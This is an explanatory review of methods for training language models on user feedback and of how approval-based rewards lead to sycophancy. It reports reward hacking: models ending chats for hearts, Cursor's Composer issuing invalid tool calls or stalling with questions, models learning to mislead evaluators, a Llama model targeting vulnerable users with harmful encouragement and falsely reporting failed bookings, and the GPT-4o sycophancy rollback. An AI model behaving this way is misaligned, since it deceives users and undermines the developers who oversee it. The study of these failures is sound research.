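The model became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but the length of its answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Training also made the model end conversations itself, which is a case of reward hacking. Users often leave a heart to close a pleasant conversation, so messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to have one. One user who typed gibberish got a farewell every time. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

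The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and it sometimes scored proper refusals too low, because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. Filtering the training data to fix this barely helped, so the team relied on the separate safety reward. To stop the goodbyes, they suggest rewarding hearts only where the helpfulness score is already high.

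### Learning from the follow-up message

A heart gives one number for a whole answer. A follow-up message can identify the fault, and a model can usually act on it within the conversation. Kleine Buening and colleagues use that ability for training. They put the follow-up into the prompt next to the original request, with a line telling the model to let it guide the answer. The model doesn't write anything new. It only recalculates how probable each token of its old answer would have been. The advantage of token *i* is

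*Aᵢ* = log *π*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *o*) − log *π*(*yᵢ* | *x*)

where both probabilities also depend on the tokens before *yᵢ*.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model replies "YES, water is wet." and the user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after "YES" originally had a probability of 0.6, and with the objection in the prompt it has 0.1. Its advantage is

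log 0.1 − log 0.6 ≈ −1.8

and the update makes the comma less likely the next time someone asks for YES or NO. If "YES" itself goes from 0.7 to 0.8, its advantage is about +0.13, so the update slightly reinforces it. A thumbs down on the whole answer would have counted against "YES" as well.

The same rule follows from distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher. Here the teacher is the model with the follow-up in its prompt, and the student is the same model without it. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

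Σ *π*(*v* | *x*) [log *π*(*v* | *x*) − log *π*(*v* | *x*, *o*)]

The sum runs over every token *v* that could come next, and the bracket is −*A* for that token. With the teacher fixed, the gradient of the sum is the average of −*A* ∇log *π*(*v* | *x*). (A second term, the average of ∇log *π*, is zero because the probabilities add up to 1.) Reducing the divergence therefore makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, as reinforcement learning would with *A* as the score.

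When a user asks for a formal version of an email, words like "Hey" and "Quick" get large negative advantages. When the next message is unrelated to the answer, such as an arithmetic question after a request for an email, the advantages stay close to zero, so nobody has to sort the messages first.

The team trained four models on 14,000 WildFeedback conversations, which contain about 50,000 exchanges. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check. The hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding.

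| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, random WildChat conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 |
| Olmo3-7B, after fine-tuning | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 |
| Olmo3-7B, after preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 |

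The smaller Qwen gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on hard prompts. Other gains are modest, and they roughly halve when the training conversations aren't selected for feedback. Any gain from these raw conversations is still encouraging, because the models were learning from complaints about mistakes made by GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 rather than their own.

The same update can adapt a model to one person. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, Qwen3-4B beat its original version more than 85% of the time. But Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method has no way to distinguish harmless preferences from harmful ones, so it would adapt just as readily to a user who wanted something harmful.

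### Does this maximize what users want?

They also connect the advantage to the reward *r* that a user gets from an answer, under two assumptions that they call idealized:

1. The user sends message *o* with a probability proportional to *p*(*o* | *x*) · exp(*r*(*x*, *y*, *o*)), so messages that bring more reward are more likely.
2. The model with *o* in its prompt updates like a perfect Bayesian, so *π*(*y* | *x*, *o*) is proportional to *π*(*y* | *x*) · *p*(*o* | *x*, *y*).

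The advantage of a whole answer, averaged over the messages the user might send, is then

*r*(*x*, *y*) − log *Z*(*x*, *y*)

where *Z* is the factor that makes the probabilities in the first assumption add up to 1.

The term subtracted from the reward, log *Z*, depends on the answer. If an answer is worth 10 to the user whatever they write next, log *Z* is also 10 and the advantage is zero.

The second assumption doesn't fit the paper's own example. People write "I said YES or NO only" after answers that are too long. A perfect Bayesian seeing this message would infer the answer had been long, and would make the long answer more probable. The method works because the model treats the message as an instruction instead. The benchmark results are therefore much better evidence for the method than the derivation is.

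### Limiting each correction to where it fits

One message often contains several requests that should be handled differently. For example, a user who asked for a letter of under 150 words about a broken kettle might reply to the draft: "That's 200 words. Mention that I've shopped there for years. And which kettle should I buy next?" In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) have the model split such messages into parts and give each part one of three labels.

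| Part of the message | Label | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Keep it under 150 words | Fix, because every valid answer to the request must do this | Changes the model's default behaviour |
| Mention the years of custom | Spec, because a valid answer could leave it out | Trains a second adapter that suggests changes where they seem to fit |
| Which kettle to buy next | Null, because it isn't about the letter | None |

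The parts labelled Fix train an adapter called the Generalist by self-distillation, with an added term that holds the model near its old behaviour. If *H* is the distribution with the correction in the prompt and *B* the one without, training lowers

KL(*p* ‖ *H*) + 0.5 · KL(*p* ‖ *B*)

The best compromise is proportional to *H*^(2/3) · *B*^(1/3). The comma after "YES" has probability 0.1 under *H* and 0.6 under *B*. If the only alternative is to stop there, the compromise gives the comma a probability of about 0.21, so the anchor makes the correction noticeably milder.

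The other adapter, the Specialist, reads the request and the Generalist's answer. It either approves the answer or writes a short instruction, which the Generalist follows to revise its answer once. The Specialist's training data includes many cases where the right decision is to approve the answer.

The team trained two models on 15,000 pieces of feedback from real WildChat users. "Plain self-distillation" in the table is the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues.

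| Model | Version | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Original | 82.6 | 44.5 | 62.3 |
| | Plain self-distillation | 79.8 | 41.8 | 60.5 |
| | Generalist only | 84.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 |
| | Both adapters | 86.4 | 47.7 | 62.2 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Original | 65.9 | 63.8 | 52.3 |
| | Plain self-distillation | 63.5 | 60.8 | 50.5 |
| | Generalist only | 67.3 | 64.3 | 52.2 |
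| | Both adapters | 69.7 | 66.4 | 52.2 |

Plain self-distillation made both models worse than no training, although its inventors had reported gains with the same Qwen model. The two teams selected different conversations and scored IFEval by different rules, and researchers rarely tune another team's method as carefully as their own. At the least, gains from raw follow-ups seem to depend heavily on the experimental setup.

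For Qwen, 19% of the parts of real users' messages were labelled Fix, 43% Spec and 38% Null, so most of what users wrote was no reason to change how the model answers everyone. When the team trained on Fix and Spec parts through the same adapter, Ministral's IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 67.6. Without examples of leaving an answer alone, it fell to 57.6. The labels aren't perfect, but an independent model agreed with 83% to 85% of them on real messages.

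The method did even better with simulated users, raising Qwen's average on a benchmark called MemoryBench from 49.2 to 55.9, while plain self-distillation reached 49.6. But simulated users are easier to learn from. A judge model rated 97% of their feedback as fully usable, compared with 50% of the real users' feedback.

### Training on what the user kept

Programmers often fix a bad suggestion without commenting on it, and the fixed version is a ready-made training example. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Echo*, collect these from CodeBuddy, Tencent's coding assistant, which suggests code at the cursor:

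1. The system records the code before and after the cursor when it makes a suggestion.
2. It watches the gap between them while the programmer accepts, edits or overwrites the suggestion.
3. When the programmer moves on to another file or changes the surrounding code, it takes whatever is now in the gap.
4. A language model cuts this down to the next logical step, since the programmer may have gone on to write twenty more lines.
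5. Filters remove broken code, passwords, and cases where it isn't clear whether the assistant should have suggested anything.

The model is then fine-tuned in the ordinary way to produce the remaining text from the surrounding code. Some examples have an empty output, because sometimes the model should suggest nothing. In a set of 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best. With more, the model made too few suggestions.

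Over five months, the share of suggestions that Tencent's own programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. External users accepted 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the version without this training, so the model hadn't just learned Tencent's coding style. The share of all code inside the company that came from the model also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3%, which suggests that the model didn't raise its acceptance rate merely by limiting itself to obvious suggestions. The team kept improving the filters and the mix of examples during those months, so the edits can't account for the whole gain.

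Dong and colleagues acknowledge that code a programmer keeps may be a quick workaround rather than a proper solution, and that telling the two apart becomes more important as the model improves.

### Cursor's five-hour loop

Companies have begun to run such training continuously, though the only public descriptions are their own and nobody outside has checked the results. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its model Composer on live sessions. (Daily Dose of Data Science dates the description to March 2026.) Each cycle collects billions of tokens from sessions with the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards, and updates all the model's weights. Cursor releases the new version if it passes a set of tests. A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

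In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay fell by 10.3%. The improvements are small, and Cursor doesn't report sample sizes or margins of error.

The loop also produced two cases of reward hacking. In one, Composer began to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Composer needs correctly formatted tool calls to read files and run commands, and Cursor originally discarded sessions with an invalid call. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task that Composer solves with probability *p*, a proper attempt earns 2*p* − 1 on average, which is negative when *p* is below one half. An invalid call earned nothing, so it was the better choice on those tasks. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

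In the other case, Composer asked more and more clarifying questions in place of risky edits. This was harder to spot because asking clarifying questions is often desirable. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid losing points for a bad edit by asking a question instead. Its editing rate started to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate was stable.

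Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use, because real users want their work done and will object. This is plausible for broken tool calls but less convincing for polite questions, which users may tolerate for weeks. Cursor itself reports that it caught the problem through monitoring.

A single reward for a long session also doesn't show which decision was wrong. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added written feedback on specific mistakes, such as a bad tool call or a confusing explanation.

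### Shopify's panel of critics

Shopify, whose software runs online shops, describes a loop that relies much less on users' reactions. Its agent answers merchants' questions about their own shops, for instance which products are nearly out of stock, by writing and running database queries. The loop starts with a scoring guide for completeness, execution, response quality and safety. Two product experts apply it separately to 25 random conversations, and Shopify measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

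*κ* = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is how often the experts agree and *pₑ* is how often they would agree by chance. Suppose two experts each approve 80% of the conversations and agree with each other on 80%. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, by chance, so kappa is 0.38. Shopify treats a value around 0.2 as a sign that the guide is too vague.

The experts' scores and reasons then go into tuning a judge model, and the daily cycle begins:

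1. The judge finds anonymized conversations that went badly.
2. Several leading models criticize each one, and another model merges their critiques into a single hint.
3. The system inserts the hint before the user's turn and replays the conversation from there.
4. If the judge approves the new version, it becomes training data. If not, paid experts correct it.
5. A smaller model trains on the repaired conversations, old and new, and then by GRPO with the judge's score as the reward.

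Old conversations stay in the training set to limit drift. Shopify says the small model now does better than the leading model it replaced, but publishes no quality scores. It estimates the cost at about $1 million a year instead of $27 million. The saving comes from running a smaller model, which the training made good enough for the job. Much depends on the judge, since it picks the failures, approves the repairs and sets the reward. Shopify tests the judge by making one behaviour worse on purpose and checking that the right score drops. It also compares the judge's scores with the results of earlier live tests.

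### Why the data have to be fresh

Cursor uses such short cycles mainly to keep the data on-policy, so that each version learns from its own answers. Suppose users want a coding model to ask a question before 20% of risky edits, but it asks before only 5%. Training on its logs raises the rate. If the developer is still training on those logs when the rate reaches 20%, the rate will keep rising, because the logs come from a model that asked too rarely. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data can cause this kind of overshoot.

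Li and colleagues give a bound on the error. If no single position in a text can contribute more than *G* to the update, then an update from logged answers differs from one with fresh answers by at most

2*G* · *D*

where *D* measures how differently the current model would have written. It is 0 if the model would produce the same partial answers equally often and 1 if there is no overlap. With *D* at 0.05, the error is at most a tenth of *G*. Developers can also correct for old data by reweighting it, but for that they need the probabilities that the earlier model gave to its tokens. A company can store these for its own model, while WildChat doesn't include them for GPT-4.

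Fresh data have a weakness too, because a model can't learn much from its own answers if they never come close to the right one. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model on mathematics problems it had failed in all of 128 attempts. A copy of the model was given useful information about each problem, and the original learned from that copy. The original improved substantially when it trained on answers the copy had written, but hardly improved when it trained on its own answers, with the copy only adjusting the probabilities. In another test with invented facts, models that trained on their own answers learned long answers later than short ones, probably because adjusting the probabilities for the tenth word helps little until the model gets the first nine right.

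Their solution keeps the model's answer up to the mistake and has the informed copy rewrite only the faulty part. It beat the strongest rival methods by 2.7% to 7.5% on mathematics, code, WebShop and a simulated household. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, also found that precise feedback helps. A critique that followed the model's own steps beat a reference solution by 5.3 points, because it changed only the tokens where the reasoning failed. In production, Echo gets past the same limit by using code from the programmer rather than the model, and Shopify does so by using hints.

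### What each method needs from users

| Method | What has to be true of the user |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on approved answers | Knows whether the task succeeded and gives a clear verdict |
| Reward model for hearts | Leaves hearts because an answer was good, not because the conversation is over |
| Self-distillation from follow-ups | Is right about the fault, and wants what others with the same request would want |
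| Selective learning | Is right about the fault |
| Echo | Fixed the code properly before moving on |
| Cursor's loop | Removes bad edits or complains about them |
| Shopify's loop | Brings the kinds of request that future users will bring |

Selective learning removes one of self-distillation's assumptions but keeps the other. Suppose a user asks for a letter that states a buyer's rights correctly, then insists that it include a right to a refund after ten years. The model has to judge whether every valid letter would include that right, and if it lacks the legal knowledge to do so, the false claim can become part of its default behaviour. In Shopify's loop, the user's mistake would matter less because the judge makes the final decision. But a merchant with a justified complaint also has no direct influence, and the conversation may never be picked for repair if the scoring guide doesn't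 cover the problem.

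## What happens when users approve of bad answers?

People sometimes approve of bad answers, but most ways of learning from users treat approval as a sign of a good one. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists four reasons why people approve of bad answers. The table shows how each could affect a dispute over a refund.

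| Reason | Example | What would reveal the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| The user likes agreement | A customer praises a chatbot for wrongly saying that the law is on their side | Someone who knows the law |
| The user judges too early | A customer likes a furious letter, and a week later the shop stops replying | Asking the customer again after a week |
| The user can't see the outcome | A shop's chatbot reports that it has paid a refund, but the payment failed | The shop's payment records |
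| The user wants to corrupt the model | Someone praises insulting letters so that the model will write more of them | An independent check of the letters |

The first three reasons apply to honest users, and collecting more of their ratings doesn't help. Averaging many ratings cancels out careless clicks, but not a preference for flattery that most raters share.

### People reward agreement

Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them when they are wrong. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how people respond to models trained on their own preferences. They fine-tuned two versions of Llama 3.1 8B, one for everybody and one that adapts to each person, on ratings that 1,500 people had given to chatbots' answers in 2023. Two years after those ratings, 530 of the same people, from 52 countries, talked to both versions and the original without knowing which was which.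 They rated the fine-tuned versions 4.3 and 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale.

GPT-5.4 also scored the fine-tuned versions as more sycophantic, by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend. But flattery seems to explain only a small part of their lead. With length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with 2.25 more rating points, and each extra point of specificity, meaning concrete and tailored advice, with 4.88. Fine-tuning raised specificity by 0.46 points, which corresponds to about 2.2 rating points, compared with about 1.1 for the increase in sycophancy. These are correlations, so the split is rough, but it suggests that people mostly wanted useful details, and that training also made the model more flattering because flattery raised ratings a little.

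Feedback may not be the only source of sycophancy. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier studies disagree about whether pretrained models are already sycophantic.

Users of Anthropic's Claude also give high ratings to conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had a model classify more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users let the model make a moral judgment or personal decision for them. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Severe cases are rare, and the most common type, a severe risk of false beliefs, occurs in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. The ratings also apply to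 whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

### Ratings that come too early

Some of these users had already acted on what Claude wrote, for instance by sending a message it had drafted to a former partner. Several regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", and their conversations got far fewer thumbs up than average. But users who had come to believe something false still rated their conversations above average. So waiting for the consequences corrects a rating only if the user recognizes them as bad.

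Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, measured how much a rating can change once the outcome is known. In their simulated shop, a chatbot knows the features of three products and a buyer has to ask about them. The buyer's true benefit is

- 0 if they buy nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the feature they need
- the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid, if it has the feature

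A buyer who pays £40 for a suitable kettle when another costs £30 scores 0.75.

The team trained one chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a simulation showed how the purchase turned out. A language model played the buyers during training, but 200 real people tested the trained chatbots.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
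|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average true benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Immediate satisfaction was almost the same for the two chatbots, although one of them left buyers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one published example, the chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two products had the screen resolution the buyer needed. A pleasant falsehood can't improve the product, but it raises the buyer's expectations, which an immediate rating partly measures. The effect is unusually clear in this experiment because each buyer needed one feature that the product either had or lacked, whereas few requests for advice have such a definite outcome.

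### Answers that people can't check

People can also approve of a wrong answer because checking it is too much work. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They recruited 35 experienced readers to judge answers about long texts, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to judge programs, with ten minutes per program. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments, so they had reason to be careful.

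After training, evaluators approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often, and answers about texts 6.0 or 9.4 points more often, depending on the reward model. The share of correct answers barely changed. With a reward model made for questions about texts, evaluators accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers to those questions, up from 41.0% before training.

The programming reward shows how this happens. The students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the team imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. A wrong program that passed both tests received the same reward as a correct one. The model learned to write programs that pass simple tests and fail harder ones, and its code also became less readable, although nobody had trained it to mislead anyone.

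### Feedback meant to do harm

Someone who wants to corrupt a model can give false praise or false complaints. The risk is probably greatest on subjects that few people ask about. A hundred false ratings would have little effect among a million about emails, but they could outnumber the honest ones on a rare topic.

Developers can limit how much feedback they count from any one account, as OpenAI did with customers' prompts for InstructGPT. They can also check an account's ratings on cases where they already know the right answer, and ignore accounts that are often wrong in the same direction. Such filters worked well against Meta's simulated trolls. But a malicious user can adapt to a filter, and the filter may also exclude honest users with unusual tastes. Developers also have to check some of the answers independently, since ratings can't prove that other ratings are false.

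### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later because it was too sycophantic. The main source is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

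An update like this combines many small changes that OpenAI first tests separately. This one changed the use of feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data were. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers and likely amplified the shift. Its early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that several may have combined to cause the sycophancy. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

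Two changes that look harmless can do harm together. For example, suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while a new reward scores them 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight of the primary reward | Weight of new rewards | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With one new reward weighted at 0.2, the honest answer still scores higher. If a second team adds a similar one, the flattering answer scores higher, even though each team's own test looked fine. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, and the other changes may not have involved rewards.

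Before release, the update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

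On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report a simpler cause in their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees and write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to the weight given to conversations that users had liked. This fits the company's account but leaves out its caution about the other changes. Without a published experiment that removes one change at a time, we can't tell how much each contributed.

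They also report that the restored version, from late March, had itself been too sycophantic. The rollback therefore removed the most obvious flattery but not the underlying problem. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, said at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to give testers' impressions more weight, and to let some users try new versions early. It also promised to block a release over problems with the model's behaviour, even if the A/B tests look good. This last promise is the most important, because testers had doubts before the release and OpenAI went ahead on the strength of favourable test results.

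A shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That will help only if the company measures satisfaction well. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the flattering version were more likely to come back every day, so a measure based on return visits would also have favoured the update.

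### Repeated training on thumbs up and down

Half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams and colleagues had tested what happens when a model trains repeatedly on such ratings. They started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be safe, and repeated three steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users.
2. The simulated users' reactions supply examples marked thumbs up or thumbs down.
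3. The model trains on these examples with KTO, a method that needs only a good or bad mark for each answer instead of a comparison between two.

The experiment had four settings, which cover the first three reasons for mistaken approval.

| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
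| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking a ticket with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant first experience | To leave out the risks |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting, even though the model started out behaving well in nearly all cases and KTO could reward a harmful answer only after the model had produced one by chance.

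In these first runs, every simulated user rewarded harmful responses. For the therapy setting, the team then cut the share of these users to 2%, while the other 98% rewarded good advice. The prompt described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful habits in the 2% and still gave the rest good advice.

Such a small group can have this effect because the model can distinguish its members from other users. Suppose encouragement gets a reward of 1 from a vulnerable user and −1 from anyone else, and good advice gets the opposite. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that treats everyone alike averages 0.96 by giving good advice and −0.96 by giving encouragement, so training favours good advice. A model that recognizes the vulnerable users can get 1 from everybody by encouraging only them. Treating them differently still raises the average reward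 if the group is smaller, though by less. Training may take longer to find the behaviour, and a developer who looks only at averages will hardly notice it. After training with 2% vulnerable users, the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity were no different from those of the original.

### Filters that made the harm subtler

Williams and colleagues tried using GPT-4o mini to filter out harmful conversations before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions of the filter was clearly best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to discourage users from booking at all, for example by asking if they were sure about New York in this weather. The filter didn't flag this as harmful. Cursor's coding model similarly learned to avoid risky edits by asking questions.

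In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o mini could recognize most of the harm, and using it as a filter removed a large share of the conversations. The model trained on the remaining conversations still learned bad behaviour from borderline cases.

Mixing in standard safety data didn't work well either. Even when these data made up 75% of the training examples, the model in the therapy setting remained harmful. It did better on safety benchmarks, though, so a developer who relied on them would have been more confident about a model that was no safer.

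### How far simulated users limit the result

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward harm, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects training, not how often people give it. They call the advice setting unrealistic because harmful choices in it always led to good experiences. They also accept that most people in a conversation like therapy may prefer a hard truth. Their argument depends only on a few people not preferring it, and the ratings of Claude suggest that such users exist. A test with real vulnerable people would be hard to justify.

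Kirk and colleagues later compared simulated users with real ones by having GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants. When GPT-4o was given a participant's own conversations, it picked that person's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings matched their rankings 69% of the time. On average, though, the simulated users ranked the models much as real people did and rewarded sycophancy about equally. This kind of simulation seems fairly good at reproducing a general liking for flattery but poor at predicting what a particular person will reward. The 2% result depends on such individual differences, so it is less certain than the finding that training on approval makes a model more agreeable.

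### Nightly updates under different judges

The WebShop results mentioned earlier belong to a larger study by Kongsilp, with 127 runs in five experiments. Without training, the model scored 14 out of 100. After two weeks of nightly training, it scored 63 when the judge had access to the true outcome and 27 when the model judged itself.

Models that judged themselves got worse after the first week under each of four arrangements of the trainable parameters, including some meant to protect earlier learning.

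The separate judge is a second small model that receives only the request and the user's reaction, and it does not change during a run. Kongsilp built three versions of it.

| Version | Simulated users | Scores on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 1: trained on an existing set of satisfaction labels | Say plainly whether the purchase was right | Four runs at 34–59, one at 6 |
| 2: trained on a larger model's labels | React more like people, with polite thanks after some failures | Two runs at 55 and 57, three at 0–3 |
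| 3: first decides whether the reaction is a clear verdict | The same as for version 2 | Four runs at 53–60, one at 0 |

The three collapsed runs in the second row are the ones that learned from polite thanks on the first night. The correlation of −0.81 reported earlier, between the share of failures among accepted attempts and the final score, exaggerates the effect of learning from accepted failures, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures, which raise that share. The correlation weakens to −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome.

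The first night is better evidence because all runs start from about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs with a separate judge learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and it never accepted an attempt.

A "collapse" here mostly means that the model stopped buying. The collapsed models bought something in only 4% of the test tasks, less often than before any training. In the published example of a failure that the user thanked the model for, the model had also bought nothing, which suggests that training on such examples taught the models not to buy.

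### Thanks for work that was never done

The simulated users in the shop knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp's fifth experiment instead used τ²-bench, a customer service test in which success depends on the final state of a database that the customer can't see. Two models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, handled 30 conversations a day for 30 days. They practised on airline and retail cases, while telecom cases appeared only in the tests.

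Of the conversations that version 3 of the judge accepted, 80% had failed, even though it mostly read the customers correctly and their thanks were sincere. In one, a customer wanted to cancel all their upcoming flights and ended with "That is all I needed," although the model hadn't completed the task. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved on day 0 and day 30, averaged over three runs.

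| Model and judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion, true outcome | 28 → 35 | 11 → 6 | 32 → 10 |
| 1.7 billion, customers' reactions | 25 → 2 | 11 → 3 | 33 → 8 |
| 0.6 billion, true outcome | 32 → 32 | 5 → 5 | 32 → 12 |
| 0.6 billion, customers' reactions | 35 → 35 | 5 → 5 | 31 → 17 |

On airline tasks, learning from users' reactions ruined the larger model but not the smaller one, although the smaller model's lessons were just as bad. Kongsilp's explanation is that the smaller model learned from only about two conversations a day. But the larger model didn't learn from many more (2.6 a day), so this doesn't fully explain the difference.

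How well a customer's thanks indicate success depends on the task. In conversations from before the training, the judge accepted 50% of the successful retail conversations and 6% of the failed ones, so thanks were a fairly good sign of success. For airlines, it accepted 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so thanks were a sign of failure. One likely reason is that the agent should refuse some airline requests, and people seldom thank anyone for a refusal.

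In the runs judged by the true outcome, all the lessons were correct, but about three quarters came from airline cases, where these small models succeed most often, even though there were more than twice as many retail cases to practise on. The larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 13%, mainly because of telecom. The gain on airline tasks and the loss on retail tasks are both small enough to be noise, but telecom scores fell in all six runs. So even a perfect judge can produce an unbalanced set of lessons if it accepts only successes and the model succeeds mostly at one kind of task. There was no τ²-bench run without training to show how much the scores vary by themselves.

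The whole study is also limited because both models are tiny, all the users were simulated, and most conditions had three to five runs. In the shop, a rejected attempt led to a second try and some preference training under every judge except the true outcome, so part of that judge's advantage may come from the simpler training.

### What helps against a mistaken judge?

Training the model can't make a frozen, separate judge more lenient, but the model can still learn what the judge overlooks. The filters of Williams and colleagues were frozen too, and the booking model learned a form of harm that they let through. A frozen judge also has trouble with new kinds of task. Kongsilp retrained version 2, leaving out one type of task at a time. The target was to mistake at most 3% of negative reactions for approval, but the version trained without booking and ordering tasks mistook 8.1% of negative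 reactions to those tasks.

Abstaining when a reaction is unclear prevents many mistakes. Of the recorded reactions in which users complained politely or gave up, version 2 classified 15.8% as successes and version 3 classified 1.0%. These figures probably overstate the improvement, because the guide for version 3 contained an example almost identical to the reaction that version 2 had misclassified.

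Even a judge with a low error rate can make too many errors when the model it judges mostly fails. Suppose a judge reviews 100 attempts and accepts 60% of the successes and 5% of the failures.

| Successful attempts | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Failures among the lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 25% |
| 80 | 48 | 1 | 2% |

The judge is equally careful in both rows, but the weaker model gets far worse training data. This is a good reason to start with verified examples and rely on users' reactions only once the model is competent.

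Abstaining also leaves little to learn from. With version 3, the four healthy runs learned from about two attempts a day, compared with 20 when judged by the true outcome. Few of their lessons were wrong, but their scores fell from 53–60 on day 14 to 9–22 on day 60. Scarcity may not be the cause, since runs in an earlier experiment had learned from even less and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests settling this with a judge that knows the true outcome but accepts only two attempts a day.

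Checking the outcome has the best evidence. In the year-long WebShop run that used the true outcome, the score stayed between 55 and 64 from the second week on. Checking is also the only one of these remedies that helps when a customer sincerely thanks a model for a refund that never arrived. A shop can look up the payment in its records, and a software company can run tests. When the outcome comes later, a developer can wait to see whether the customer returns the product or complains again before counting an answer as good. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome, which works as long as the chatbot's claims don't influence the simulation.

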